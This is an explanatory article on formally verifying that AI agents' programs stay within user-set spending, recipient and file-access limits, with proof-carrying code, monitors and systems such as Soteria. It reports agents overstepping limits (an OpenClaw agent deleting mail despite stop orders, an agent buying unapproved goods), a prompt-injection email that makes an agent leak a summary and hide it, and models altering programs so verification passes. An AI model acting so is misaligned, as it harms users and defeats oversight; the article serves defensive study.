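# Proving That Agent-Written Programs Respect User-Stated Limits: Spending Caps, Recipient Restrictions and File-Access Bounds

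## Delegated limits and what it means to prove them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools on a user's behalf. An agent with access to a user's bank account, for example, can pay a bill as well as answer questions about it. Users usually limit this authority in ordinary words, by stating how much the agent may spend, whom it may write to or which folder it may access. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, offers a way to turn these limits into statements that a machine can check, and to prove before a program runs that it will stay within them.

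A proof of this kind holds for every run of the program, including runs nobody has tried. But it covers only the limit as somebody wrote it down, and it holds only as long as the tools behave as described.

### Tool calls, and programs made of them

A language model by itself produces text. To act, it emits a structured request, known as a tool call, such as "pay 80 euros to Acme". Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. In the simplest arrangement, the model makes one call at a time and reads each result before making the next, until the task is finished.

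This becomes slow and expensive when a task needs many calls, because every intermediate result passes through the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from a document store into a sales database. The full text passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a two-hour meeting. Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools, using loops and conditions, and returns only the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent that worked this way and loaded only the tool descriptions it needed used 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

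For most recent models, writing Python instead of making separate tool calls does not reduce accuracy. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models the same 309 tasks in both styles, and 11 did as well or better with Python. On chains of twelve or more dependent calls, the programs scored 18.8 percentage points higher. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making separate calls altogether once a task needed more than about 70 at a time, but still made all 100 from a script. Three OpenAI models scored between 20 and 27 points lower with Python because they garbled the line breaks in their scripts, which then failed to run. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so the figures measure whether a model asks for the right calls, not what real calls would do.

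Vendors are more cautious about actions with consequences. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a developer guide to the technique, recommends programs for fetching and filtering data but advises direct calls by default for writes and for anything that needs approval, to keep the point of authorization clear. The worry is reasonable, because a person who approves a loop of payments, instead of a single payment with one payee and one amount, approves every possible run of that loop, and nobody will picture most of those runs. Verification is a way to check them all at once.

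### Why an instruction in the prompt does not bind

Most users state their limits in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) names three ways an agent can depart from the prompt: it may make a mistake, something it reads may redirect it, or it may serve interests other than the user's.

In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw deleted messages from Summer Yue's inbox after she had asked it to suggest which ones to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. By her own account, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, the mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version, and the shorter version left out her instruction. The agent kept deleting while she typed orders to stop. Fortune (2026) reports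 that the same workflow had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had collected as many as 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. These cases don't give a rate, since nobody knows how many runs went without incident.

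Redirection usually happens through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model fails to tell them apart from the user's. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to summarize her mail. One message claims that legal compliance requires sending a copy of the summary to an outside address, and tells the agent not to mention this. The agent sends the copy and leaves that message out of the summary it gives the user. An attacker could just as well use a PDF invoice, where a line such as "our bank details have changed" may be enough.

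Conflicting interests arise when the agent belongs to someone else. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The agent favors a partner hotel because the hotel pays the agency a commission, and the family cannot inspect how the agent chooses.

Training can make a model more likely to obey a limit but cannot guarantee that it will. The user could approve every action, but would then have to do much of the work that delegation was meant to save, and Meijer points out that people who face constant permission requests soon click "Allow" without reading. The remaining option is to enforce the limit outside the model, in software whose decision does not depend on what is in the model's context, what has dropped out of it, or how the model was trained.

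### Five limits and two programs

Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction:

> Pay these invoices. Spend at most 200 euros, pay only Acme, Birch and Dahl, pay each invoice once, read only /work/invoices, write only /work/report.

The folder holds three invoices: Acme for 80 euros, Birch for 70 and Dahl for 60. They add up to 210, so no program can pay all three and respect the cap. The user has probably not noticed. An agent that has not noticed either might write:

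```
total = 0
for inv in read_invoices("/work/invoices"):
    pay(inv.payee, inv.amount, inv.number)
    total = total + inv.amount
write_file("/work/report/paid.txt", total)
```

A more careful agent adds one condition, or guard:

```
total = 0
for inv in read_invoices("/work/invoices"):
    if total + inv.amount <= 200:
        pay(inv.payee, inv.amount, inv.number)
        total = total + inv.amount
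write_file("/work/report/paid.txt", total)
```

The two programs behave identically until they reach Dahl.

| Step | First program | Spent so far | Guarded program | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the folder | 0 | read the folder | 0 |
| 2 | pay Acme 80 | 80 | pay Acme 80 | 80 |
| 3 | pay Birch 70 | 150 | pay Birch 70 | 150 |
| 4 | pay Dahl 60 | 210 | skip Dahl (150 + 60 > 200) | 150 |
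| 5 | write the report | 210 | write the report | 150 |

If the folder had listed the invoices in another order, the guarded program would have paid a different pair and stopped at 140 or 130. It always leaves one firm unpaid, and the listing order, which the user didn't choose, determines which one.

The ordered record of calls, arguments and results in one run is a *trace*; the table gives two traces in shortened form. A *contract* is a precise statement of what must hold before, during or after an action or program, written so that a machine can check it. If t stands for the trace so far, and committed(t) for the sum of the amounts in its pay calls, a contract for the user's five limits looks like this:

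```
committed(t) ≤ 200
every pay call in t names Acme, Birch or Dahl
no two pay calls in t carry the same invoice number
every read in t stays inside /work/invoices
every write in t stays inside /work/report
```

Each line is an *invariant*, a statement that must stay true at every step of the run. "Pay each invoice once" could mean exactly once or at most once. The third line uses "at most once" because the cap rules out "exactly once" here.

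Contracts also apply to single calls. A *precondition* is what must be true before a call, and a *postcondition* is what the call guarantees afterwards. For `pay`, a sensible precondition is that the amount is positive and that committed(t) plus the amount is at most 200. Its postcondition is that committed has grown by exactly that amount. If the amount didn't have to be positive, a credit note for minus 50 euros would make room for 50 euros of extra spending. The guarded program doesn't check the sign, so it depends on a postcondition of `read_invoices` that every returned amount is above zero. Contracts are usually combined this way, with one call's postcondition establishing what a later call requires.

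Postconditions can easily be too weak. In Meijer's example, the request is to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the postcondition is that neither file exists afterwards. A program that deletes every text file in the folder also satisfies this postcondition. Adding a frame condition, which requires everything outside the request to stay unchanged, makes that program fail verification.

All five lines of the invoice contract are *safety properties*, which means that every violation happens at a definite point in a finite trace. The first program breaks the cap at its third payment, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. Such limits are practical to enforce because there is always a particular call to refuse. A program that does nothing respects all five limits, but it doesn't carry out the instruction's opening words, "Pay these invoices". That demand is a *liveness* property,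 because no finite trace can show that a payment will never come.

### Tests, monitors and proofs

The three common ways to gain confidence that a program keeps to its contract differ most in what they establish about runs nobody has tried.

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. On a folder that holds only the Acme and Birch invoices, the first program spends 150 euros and passes, but this does not show what will happen when Dahl's invoice arrives. Software engineers have long known that tests can reveal bugs but cannot establish that none are left. Meijer extends this point to evaluations of AI models, where the problem is worse because a model's output varies, so the same test may pass today and fail tomorrow. Yue's test inbox was also too small to trigger compaction, so the test never covered the one condition that mattered. Having the agent write a program removes part of this problem.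 The model may write a different program tomorrow, but the one it has already written does not change, and somebody can examine it.

A *runtime monitor* is a program that inspects each call as the agent requests it and blocks those that would break the contract. Under a monitor, the first program pays Acme and Birch, and the monitor blocks the payment to Dahl. Even in untried runs, committed(t) never exceeds 200, whatever the folder contains, provided that every payment passes through the monitor. The monitor does not determine how the run ends, so the program may crash at the blocked payment, with two invoices paid and no report to tell the user which. Meijer objects that monitoring is reactive. In his mail example, the agent has already read the private messages by the time a monitor stops it from sending them. The objection is weaker for a spending cap, because the monitor blocks the payment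 before the money moves and the harm is a half-finished job. It is stronger when an early call that looks harmless already does part of the damage.

*Static verification* proves, before execution, that every possible run meets the contract. The proof that the guarded program respects the cap uses a loop invariant, which is that `total` equals committed(t) and is at most 200 at the start of each pass. Before the first pass both are 0, so the invariant holds. If the guard fails during a pass, the program pays nothing. If it succeeds, `total` plus the amount is at most 200. The payment raises committed(t) to that sum, and the next line updates `total` to match. In both cases the invariant holds at the start of the next pass, so it also holds when the loop ends. A verifier reduces this argument to logical formulas, called verification conditions, and checks them mechanically.

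The argument does not depend on there being three invoices or on the figure of 80 euros, so it holds for an empty folder and for a folder of ten thousand. The same attempt on the first program fails at the line with `pay`, because nothing there bounds the sum. It fails even if the invoices in today's folder would fit under the cap.

The attempt also reveals faults that have not shown up in the example so far. With the three invoices in the folder, the guarded program respects all five limits, but it never checks the payee. If a fourth firm's invoice replaces Dahl's, say one from Crane for 40 euros, the program pays it, for a total of 190 euros. If Birch's invoice is saved twice, the program may pay Birch twice. A verifier that must account for every possible folder will therefore accept the program for the cap but reject it for recipients and repeated payments, until the agent adds the missing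 checks or somebody can vouch that such folders never occur.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a talk by Meijer, works through a proof of this type in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked mathematics. Meijer was motivated partly by an incident in which Claude Code blanked one of his source files while he wasn't watching. The plan in the example reads that file and reports its length, and the theorem states that the plan deletes nothing. The proof must cover every string the read could return. The theorem is about the whole computation because an agent could delete files or empty an account and then finish with an acceptable sentence, and a check on that sentence alone would miss the harm.

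The methods can also be combined. Meijer compares this to Java, where a verifier inspects code before it runs, and the runtime system still checks each array index because the verifier cannot determine in advance whether it will be in bounds.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea that an untrusted program should come with a proof is about thirty years old. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), an operating-system kernel, the most privileged part of a computer's software, publishes a safety policy. To run its own code in the kernel, an application must supply the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the kernel validates the proof.

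A year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method. The recipient, or code consumer, sets the policy, which includes preconditions and postconditions for the consumer's functions and the producer's. The producer does the hard part of finding the proof, which may take a great deal of computing time or human help. The consumer checks the proof once with a small, fast validator and can then run the program any number of times with no further checks.

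The scheme is attractive because the recipient has to trust only the validator and the soundness of the policy. A digital signature establishes who wrote a program, but trustworthy people make errors, and some turn malicious. With a proof, the recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either validation fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Ciliberto and colleagues compare the division of labour to a puzzle, whose solution is much easier to check than to find.

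By 1998 researchers had applied the method to mobile agents, which then meant programs that move from machine to machine and run on each. They covered memory safety, rules on access to data, bounds on the use of resources, and boundaries that keep one component out of another's internal data. The data-access rules and resource bounds correspond to the file restrictions and spending cap in the invoice example. Gilmore and Prowse, in *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, later built a prototype for Java in which the recipient states a resource limit and refuses any downloaded program without a valid proof that it stays within the limit. Appel and Felten (2001), in *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, extended the range of limits to the order in which a program makes its calls and to a rule that it forward no network packet more than once. That last rule is very close to the user's third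 limit, with invoices in place of packets.

Appel and Felten also asked how anyone can be sure that a formal policy means what its author intended. In their hypothetical example, the designer of an existing system for Java programs adds a rule that a program may not exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable, intending to force every program to request memory first. But the system's formal language treated readability as a fixed fact about an address, so memory that would become readable only after a request already counted as readable. A program that exited immediately without requesting memory could therefore have a valid proof, and the validator would correctly accept it.

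In the recent proposals, the untrusted author is a language model. Meijer wants a proof for the whole program before it starts, while Ciliberto and colleagues require one for each tool call, so that the agent can change its plan as results come in. Both rely on machines to find the proofs. The human labour this used to take did much to keep formal methods out of everyday software. Payments are harder to model than what the policies of the 1990s covered, which was memory and processor instructions on the machine that received the code. A formal model can describe those almost exactly, but a payment is recorded in a bank's ledger, and the checker has access only to what the bank's software reports.

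### What to ask of any limit

For each limit a user states, we need to settle whether someone can write it down precisely, whether a machine can check it, and whether the records the machine checks are accurate.

A limit such as "at most 200 euros" is easy to express in symbols, but it is harder to formalize whether a hotel suits a family. The closest Ciliberto and colleagues get is to have both parties appoint an expert in advance, for instance a particular model with a particular prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. A rule can also be precise and still differ from what the user wanted, which is called a failure of adequacy. Mint reports that the reviewer Matt Robb had set a permission for Meta's Muse agent to "Always" and assumed that it would still ask him about offers. Instead, it accepted 600 dollars for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address.

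Checking a limit requires seeing every relevant action. Annica Benning's shopping agent sends her an approval link for credit-card purchases. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, she describes how it bought a bikini she had never approved. The rule was clear enough, but the approval step covered only cards, and the shop charged the order to store credit.

No proof about the program can establish fidelity, the match between records and world. The proof for the guarded loop concerns the sum of the amounts in its pay calls. If two approved invoices come to exactly 200 euros and the bank adds a one-euro fee to each transfer, 202 euros leave the account and the proof is still valid. Similarly, Meijer's no-deletion theorem would remain true of the plan even if the software executing it deleted a file on every read.

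## Checking a whole program before it runs

Meijer describes the general design for checking an agent's program in advance as "generate, verify, then execute". The model writes the complete program. A verifier then checks it against the contract, and no tool runs until the check succeeds. If the check fails, the verifier reports which requirement the program might break, and the model revises and resubmits the program.

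Meijer's programs are workflows in a restricted format, written as a list of named steps. Each step gives one tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the next step. The model writes the whole workflow before any tool returns a result, so the workflow refers to the user's mail only by a name such as `emails_fetched`. A malicious email can't add a step, because the steps are already fixed when the software fetches it. Software can also show the user the whole plan in plain sentences before it runs.

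Tool descriptions are more dangerous, since the model reads them before it writes the workflow. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of a mail-fetching tool contains an instruction to send summaries of all mail to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it will add the step to the workflow, and only the verification stage can catch it.

A check before execution also needs the complete plan, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out. An agent that decides on each action after reading the last result has no complete plan to check. Conditions in the program help, because they let the agent specify in advance how to handle each kind of result, but only the kinds it foresees.

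### From a program to formulas

A verifier analyzes the program's text without running it and produces a logical formula, called a verification condition, for each place where the program could violate the contract. If all the formulas are true, the program meets the contract on every run.

The payment line in the guarded invoice program changes the amount committed so far from c to c + a, where a is the amount of the current invoice. For the cap to hold after the payment, c + a ≤ 200 must hold before it. Verifiers find such conditions mechanically by taking what must be true after a change and replacing the old value with the new one. If the program keeps its variable `total` equal to c, the result is total + a ≤ 200, which is the guard that the more careful agent wrote and could have calculated from the contract.

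The verifier must now show that this requirement follows from what it knows at that line:

```
total = c  and  c ≤ 200  and  a > 0  and  total + a ≤ 200
    implies   c + a ≤ 200
```

It passes the formula to a solver such as Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver looks for a case where everything before "implies" is true and the conclusion is false. Here, that would require total + a to be at most 200 and c + a to be more than 200, with total equal to c. No such case exists, so the formula is true for all amounts.

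For the first program, which has no guard, the verifier has one assumption fewer:

```
total = c  and  c ≤ 200  and  a > 0
    implies   c + a ≤ 200
```

This time the solver finds a counterexample, c = 150 and a = 60, for which the assumptions hold but the payment brings the sum to 210. These are the values just before the program pays Dahl, but the solver could have returned c = 200 and a = 1 instead, because the contents of today's folder are not part of its input. The agent can use the failing line and the values to repair the program, for example by adding the guard. The verifier then checks the new program from the beginning, so the proof does not depend on whether the agent interpreted the counterexample correctly.

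Sometimes the solver runs out of time and returns neither a proof nor a counterexample. A strict checker must then reject the program, even though it may be safe. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses Z3 as its solver. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) describes a workflow shaped by Z3's abilities and by the difficulty of verifying large programs reliably. The workflow still includes human supervision.

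A proof can also succeed for a contract that is too weak. Suppose the user had set a cap of 100 euros per payment. The condition at the payment line would then be a ≤ 100. The payments of 80, 70 and 60 euros all meet it, although they total 210 euros. The condition doesn't contain c, so earlier payments have no effect on it. A cap per payment limits the total only if the number of payments is also limited. To prove a cap on the total, the verifier has to carry c from each payment to the next. What c should count is a separate problem, which belongs with spending caps.

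### Why loops need invariants

The formulas above assume that total = c and c ≤ 200 when the program reaches the payment. In code without loops, the verifier can derive these facts from the preceding lines. In a loop, the line that ran just before may be the end of an earlier pass, and the number of earlier passes is unknown to the verifier.

The verifier could check three copies of the loop body in sequence, but that proof would cover only folders with up to three invoices. The number of paths also grows quickly, because the program may pay or skip each invoice. Ten invoices allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. The loop invariant given earlier for the guarded program is that total = c and c ≤ 200 at the start of each pass. With it, the verifier can check one arbitrary pass instead of every path. The agent writes the invariant into the program next to the loop,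 and the verifier generates four conditions.

| Moment | What the verifier may assume | What it must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | total = 0, c = 0 | total = c, c ≤ 200 |
| A pass that pays | total = c, c ≤ 200, a > 0, total + a ≤ 200 | total + a = c + a, c + a ≤ 200 |
| A pass that skips | total = c, c ≤ 200, total + a > 200 | total = c, c ≤ 200 |
| After the last pass | total = c, c ≤ 200 | c ≤ 200 |

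The most obvious invariant, "spent is at most 200", holds throughout every run of the guarded program, but the verifier can't prove it without the first half of the full invariant, total = c. The guard tests `total` while the contract limits c, and only total = c connects the two. Without it, the solver might return total = 0, c = 200 and a = 60, a state that no actual run reaches. The guard would then allow the payment, and c would rise to 260.

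A failed proof can therefore mean that the program is wrong or only that the invariant is too weak, and the agent has to work out which. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every loop, and for decades finding one was a job for specialists.

Language models can now often write the proofs needed for this kind of check. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust program that reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from one variable to another. To prove it correct, Claude Opus 5.5 used the invariant that both variables are non-negative and that finishing the reversal from their current values gives the expected answer. It wrote about 150 lines of proof in roughly two minutes. The published proof uses nearly the same invariant. The model did not have access to that proof while working, but could have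 seen it in training.

### Languages small enough to verify

Python is convenient for agents, but programs written in it are hard to verify. A Python program can replace the function called `pay` with another one while it runs, build new code from text, or import a library that nobody has examined. Two names can refer to the same list, so a change made through one is also visible through the other. A verifier has to rule out all of these possibilities before it can rely on even a simple line, such as the one that updates `total`.

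Rust prevents some of them. For instance, while a program holds an exclusive reference to a value, nothing else can change that value. This lets Serbanuta and colleagues translate Rust programs into mathematical functions in Lean. Still, they had to re-encode the program or part of its specification for 27 of 1,007 short contest problems. Their tools had no model of floating-point arithmetic, and Rust's standard hash maps (tables for fast lookup) introduced assumptions that their rules for proofs did not permit.

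Most designs avoid the problem by giving the agent a smaller language. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a subset of Dafny with four basic types, arrays, conditions, loops and function calls. After the proof succeeds, Dafny's translator turns the program into Python, and the guarantee holds for the Python version only if the translator is correct.

*Agentproof* (2026) keeps even less, only a graph of the steps in a workflow and the order in which they can occur. It extracts these graphs from four widely used agent frameworks and can determine, for example, whether a person must always review the work between two sensitive actions. The check takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Dead ends and missing human approvals were common in a sample of 18 workflows. Because this approach checks the order of steps and does not add up amounts, it could not prove that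 a program stays within the 200-euro cap.

### Soteria: verifying a plan with branches and data

Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, lies between these two. It represents a plan as a guarded transition system, which is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task (He, Desai and colleagues, *SOTERIA*, 2026). Each edge carries at most one action, usually a tool call, and some edges have a guard, a condition that must be true for the plan to take that edge. Every path ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the plan cannot safely continue.

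Their main example is a request to cancel an airline reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked it, cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago, and otherwise stops. The airline's policy also requires the agent to check, before cancelling, that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits this check.

For each state s, Soteria builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything the verifier knows about the plan's variables there. It combines the results that earlier tools guarantee with the guards the plan has passed. Where several paths meet, Σ(s) allows for any of them. If g is the guard on an edge, and P is the precondition of the tool it calls, Dafny has to prove two kinds of formula:

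```
Σ(s) and g   implies   P                      (the call is valid)
Σ(s)         implies   g1 or g2 or ... or gn   (some branch is open)
```

The second formula excludes plans that could get stuck before finishing. Soteria also checks that each stage is reachable, since an unreachable stage is usually a mistake.

Policy rules concern the whole run, so checking them takes more bookkeeping. The Dafny version of the plan keeps a log of the relevant calls, a step counter, and a record of which tool results contributed to each variable, all of which exist only for the proof. For the cancellation rule, an assertion at every end state requires each cancellation in the log to have an earlier check of the same reservation showing that no flight has been flown. In the example, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny rejects the plan. Soteria reports which rule was broken, and the planning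 model gets up to eight attempts to repair its plan.

Soteria verifies common procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, separately as sub-plans, then treats each one as a single tool with its own contract. This made the rest of the plan much easier to write correctly. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything as one plan.

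Soteria avoids the problem of invariants by rejecting any plan that returns to an earlier state. Its language has an action that repeats a call over a list, but Soteria would reject the guarded invoice loop as written because the loop goes back to test a running total. For three known invoices, the planner could write out the three payments and their guards in sequence, but it could not do this for a folder of unknown size.

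### What Soteria achieved

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. Fifty airline booking tasks and 114 retail order tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs, and involved files, documents and the command line. They compared Soteria with unprotected agents and with three systems that check calls during execution. Soteria had no rule violations with any model on either benchmark, a conformance rate of 100%, while none of the alternatives exceeded 93%.

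Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% with the best alternative. Some of this gain comes from having a plan at all. Without one, Opus often gathered the information for a retail order and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it had Soteria's plans.

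On Toolathlon, success rates were low, between 9.3% and 18.6% depending on the model. Opus without protection completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all within the rules, so enforcement increased the number of tasks completed within the rules but reduced the number completed overall.

Soteria's advantage in task success is also less certain with a small model. Over five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's average conformance was still clearly higher, at 100% compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

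Soteria's planner writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of each airline task with Opus from 32 cents without protection to 80 cents. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as running without protection.

To find out which parts mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
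|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With runtime monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification alone did little to reduce violations, because the proof covers only the plan. The language model that carries out the task receives the plan as a flowchart and can still call any tool. A few plans also remained unverified when the attempts ran out. But about 95% of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification with sub-plans, so most violations in that configuration probably occurred when the model departed from a correct plan. The runtime monitor prevented the remaining violations by blocking any call that would break a rule, whether or not the call was in the plan.

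This gap does not arise when ordinary software executes the verified program, as in Meijer's design, because an interpreter follows the steps as written. Soteria's strict mode has the same effect because it permits only the calls that the plan allows at its current stage. But strict mode also makes the agent less flexible. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, it blocks the harmless lookup.

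The 100% figure also needs careful reading, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. A monitor that works properly will score 100% even if the rules are wrong, and some of them are looser than the airline's policy. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formal rule accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could pay double for every delay without violating it.

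Another rule limits each gift-card payment to the balance on the card. Like the cap of 100 euros per payment, it has no running total. Suppose a card holds 100 dollars and the agent looks up the balance once, then makes two bookings that each take 80 dollars from the card. Both payments satisfy the formula. The proof would not prevent the second one, though the airline's system would presumably refuse it.

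Soteria's most distinctive result concerns rules that require a later action, such as the Toolathlon rule that the agent must read every file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce this rule when the agent requests the write, because the rule isn't broken yet and refusing the write would only stop the work. But a plan without cycles always ends, so Dafny can check that every path includes the required read before the end. If the model then departs from the plan, the monitor can detect a missing read only when the task finishes. The rule also doesn't require the agent to compare what it reads with what it meant to write.

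A verifier could use the same method to prove that every path that makes a payment also writes the invoice report, so a run could not finish normally after paying two firms without recording which ones.

### Programs that call a model

An agent's program may itself use a language model for a step such as reading the amount on a scanned invoice. No current verifier can prove what the model will return. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each such step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that the steps fit together. The proof assumes that a model step can meet its postcondition whenever its precondition holds, so this method can detect a badly assembled workflow but can't rule out a bad answer from the model.

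Banerjee and colleagues remove this assumption by wrapping every model call in a check. The program takes up to five answers from the model and returns the first that meets the postcondition. If none does, it runs a simple fallback that the verifier has already proved correct. The postcondition then holds whatever the model returns, even after retraining. The method works only for conditions that software can evaluate. A program can check that the amount is between 0 and 100 euros, but not, in general, that it is the amount printed on the invoice.

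On τ²-bench, the small model Qwen3-8B broke policy in 76.3% of retail conversations and 68.4% of airline conversations. With SEVerA, the agent committed no violations and completed 53.6% of the retail tasks and 52.6% of the airline tasks. The fallback supplied the final output in 15.6% of retail cases and 21.6% of airline cases. As with Soteria, the violation rates cover only the rules that the program enforced. SEVerA's contracts don't yet cover the resources a program consumes, so they can't limit how many model calls or tokens the agent uses.

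### Can models write programs that pass?

All of these designs depend on a model that can write both a program and its proof. Early results were mixed. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus set the first baseline on DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs that need proof annotations, with a success rate of 68%. On a later benchmark of more than 12,000 problems, the success rate for Lean was 27% at release.

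*VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand contest problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs for the Rust verifier Verus. Given a correct program and its specification, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced a valid proof on the first attempt for 13.95% of the problems.

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved in Lean all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 of these problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could revise each proof after up to 40 official checks, and 71% of the proofs passed the first check. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and two other models proved all ten at every setting, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

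The comparison with 13.95% is unfair, as Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-5.5 had a single attempt and no feedback. They therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, although it may have seen the published answers in training. The results come from the company that develops the verifier. For programs this short, finding the proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle if someone else has supplied a correct specification.

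Results are much worse when the model has to write the specification, program and proof itself. Given an English description, GPT-5.5 got all three right for 5.29% of the VeriContest problems. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system of several agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 reached 7.79% on the benchmark's problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises.

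They also show that the word "verified" can be misleading. When they reproduced an earlier method for generating Python programs via Dafny, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples on a standard set of exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs were well formed and would terminate, but generally not that their results were correct. Even when a program has a postcondition, it may be too weak to show that the program is correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass.

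Models sometimes also change the program they were asked to verify. Banerjee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add proof annotations to existing Dafny programs without altering the programs themselves. On one benchmark, 76.8% of its answers passed the verifier, but only 73.7% passed with the original program intact. When the researchers enforced the rule against changes and returned the errors to the model, the share that passed with the original program intact rose to 97.0%.

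An agent with a spending cap could likewise raise the limit in the contract to 2,000 euros, or leave the cap out, and then prove its program correct. The contract and the tool descriptions therefore have to come from outside the agent, and the checker has to confirm that they are unchanged. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem in each submission to match their own copy byte for byte, so the agent can fill in only the proof.

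## Checking each action as it is requested

A program written in advance can handle only the results its author foresaw. Suppose Birch's invoice contains a note that the amount is wrong and that a corrected invoice will follow by email. The agent has to look for the email, perhaps write to Birch, and wait for a reply that could contain almost anything. Travel bookings and negotiations raise the same problem, because the next piece of information comes from other people and nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

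An agent in this position chooses one action at a time, so the check has to happen at each tool call. A runtime monitor applies a rule written beforehand to decide by itself whether the call may run. Alternatively, the agent has to attach a proof that the call respects the contract, and the software runs the call only if the proof is valid.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) establishes a limit on what monitoring can achieve. His monitors watch a single run and stop the program when its next step would break the policy. They do not analyze the program's text, so they have no information about what it might do later or would have done with other inputs.

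Such a monitor must evaluate each run separately. It must stop any run whose steps so far would be unacceptable if the program ended there, even if a later step would have made up for them, because the program might never reach that step. It must also stop a bad run after a finite number of steps. These conditions mean that the monitor can exactly enforce only safety properties.

The rule "every payment eventually appears in the report" is not a safety property, and neither is the earlier rule about reading files back after writing them. A strict monitor would have to refuse every payment, because no payment is in the report when it is requested.

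A monitor cannot enforce rules about information flow, the passage of data from a source to a destination, for a different reason. An email reveals something about a private file if the email would have been different had the file been different, but a monitor can observe only the run that actually happens. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as one of Schneider's examples, which forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. This prevents the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages.

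The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Every payment appears in the report within an hour" is violated at a definite moment, when the hour runs out. But the monitor can only block the agent's calls, so it cannot keep the hour from running out, and stopping the agent would guarantee that nobody writes the report. Limits on spending and recipients avoid this problem as long as only the agent's calls can break them. More generally, Basin (2012) notes that rules for allowing or denying a request based on earlier ones belong to the class that Schneider's result allows.

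The result also assumes that the monitor can do nothing except stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that a monitor can enforce more if it can hold actions back and insert them later. For the reporting rule, it could hold each payment until the program writes the matching line of the report, and then release both. If the program stops before writing that line, the payment never happens and the rule still holds. However, the program has to continue without the result of the payment, so an agent that waits for the bank's confirmation number before writing the report would wait forever.

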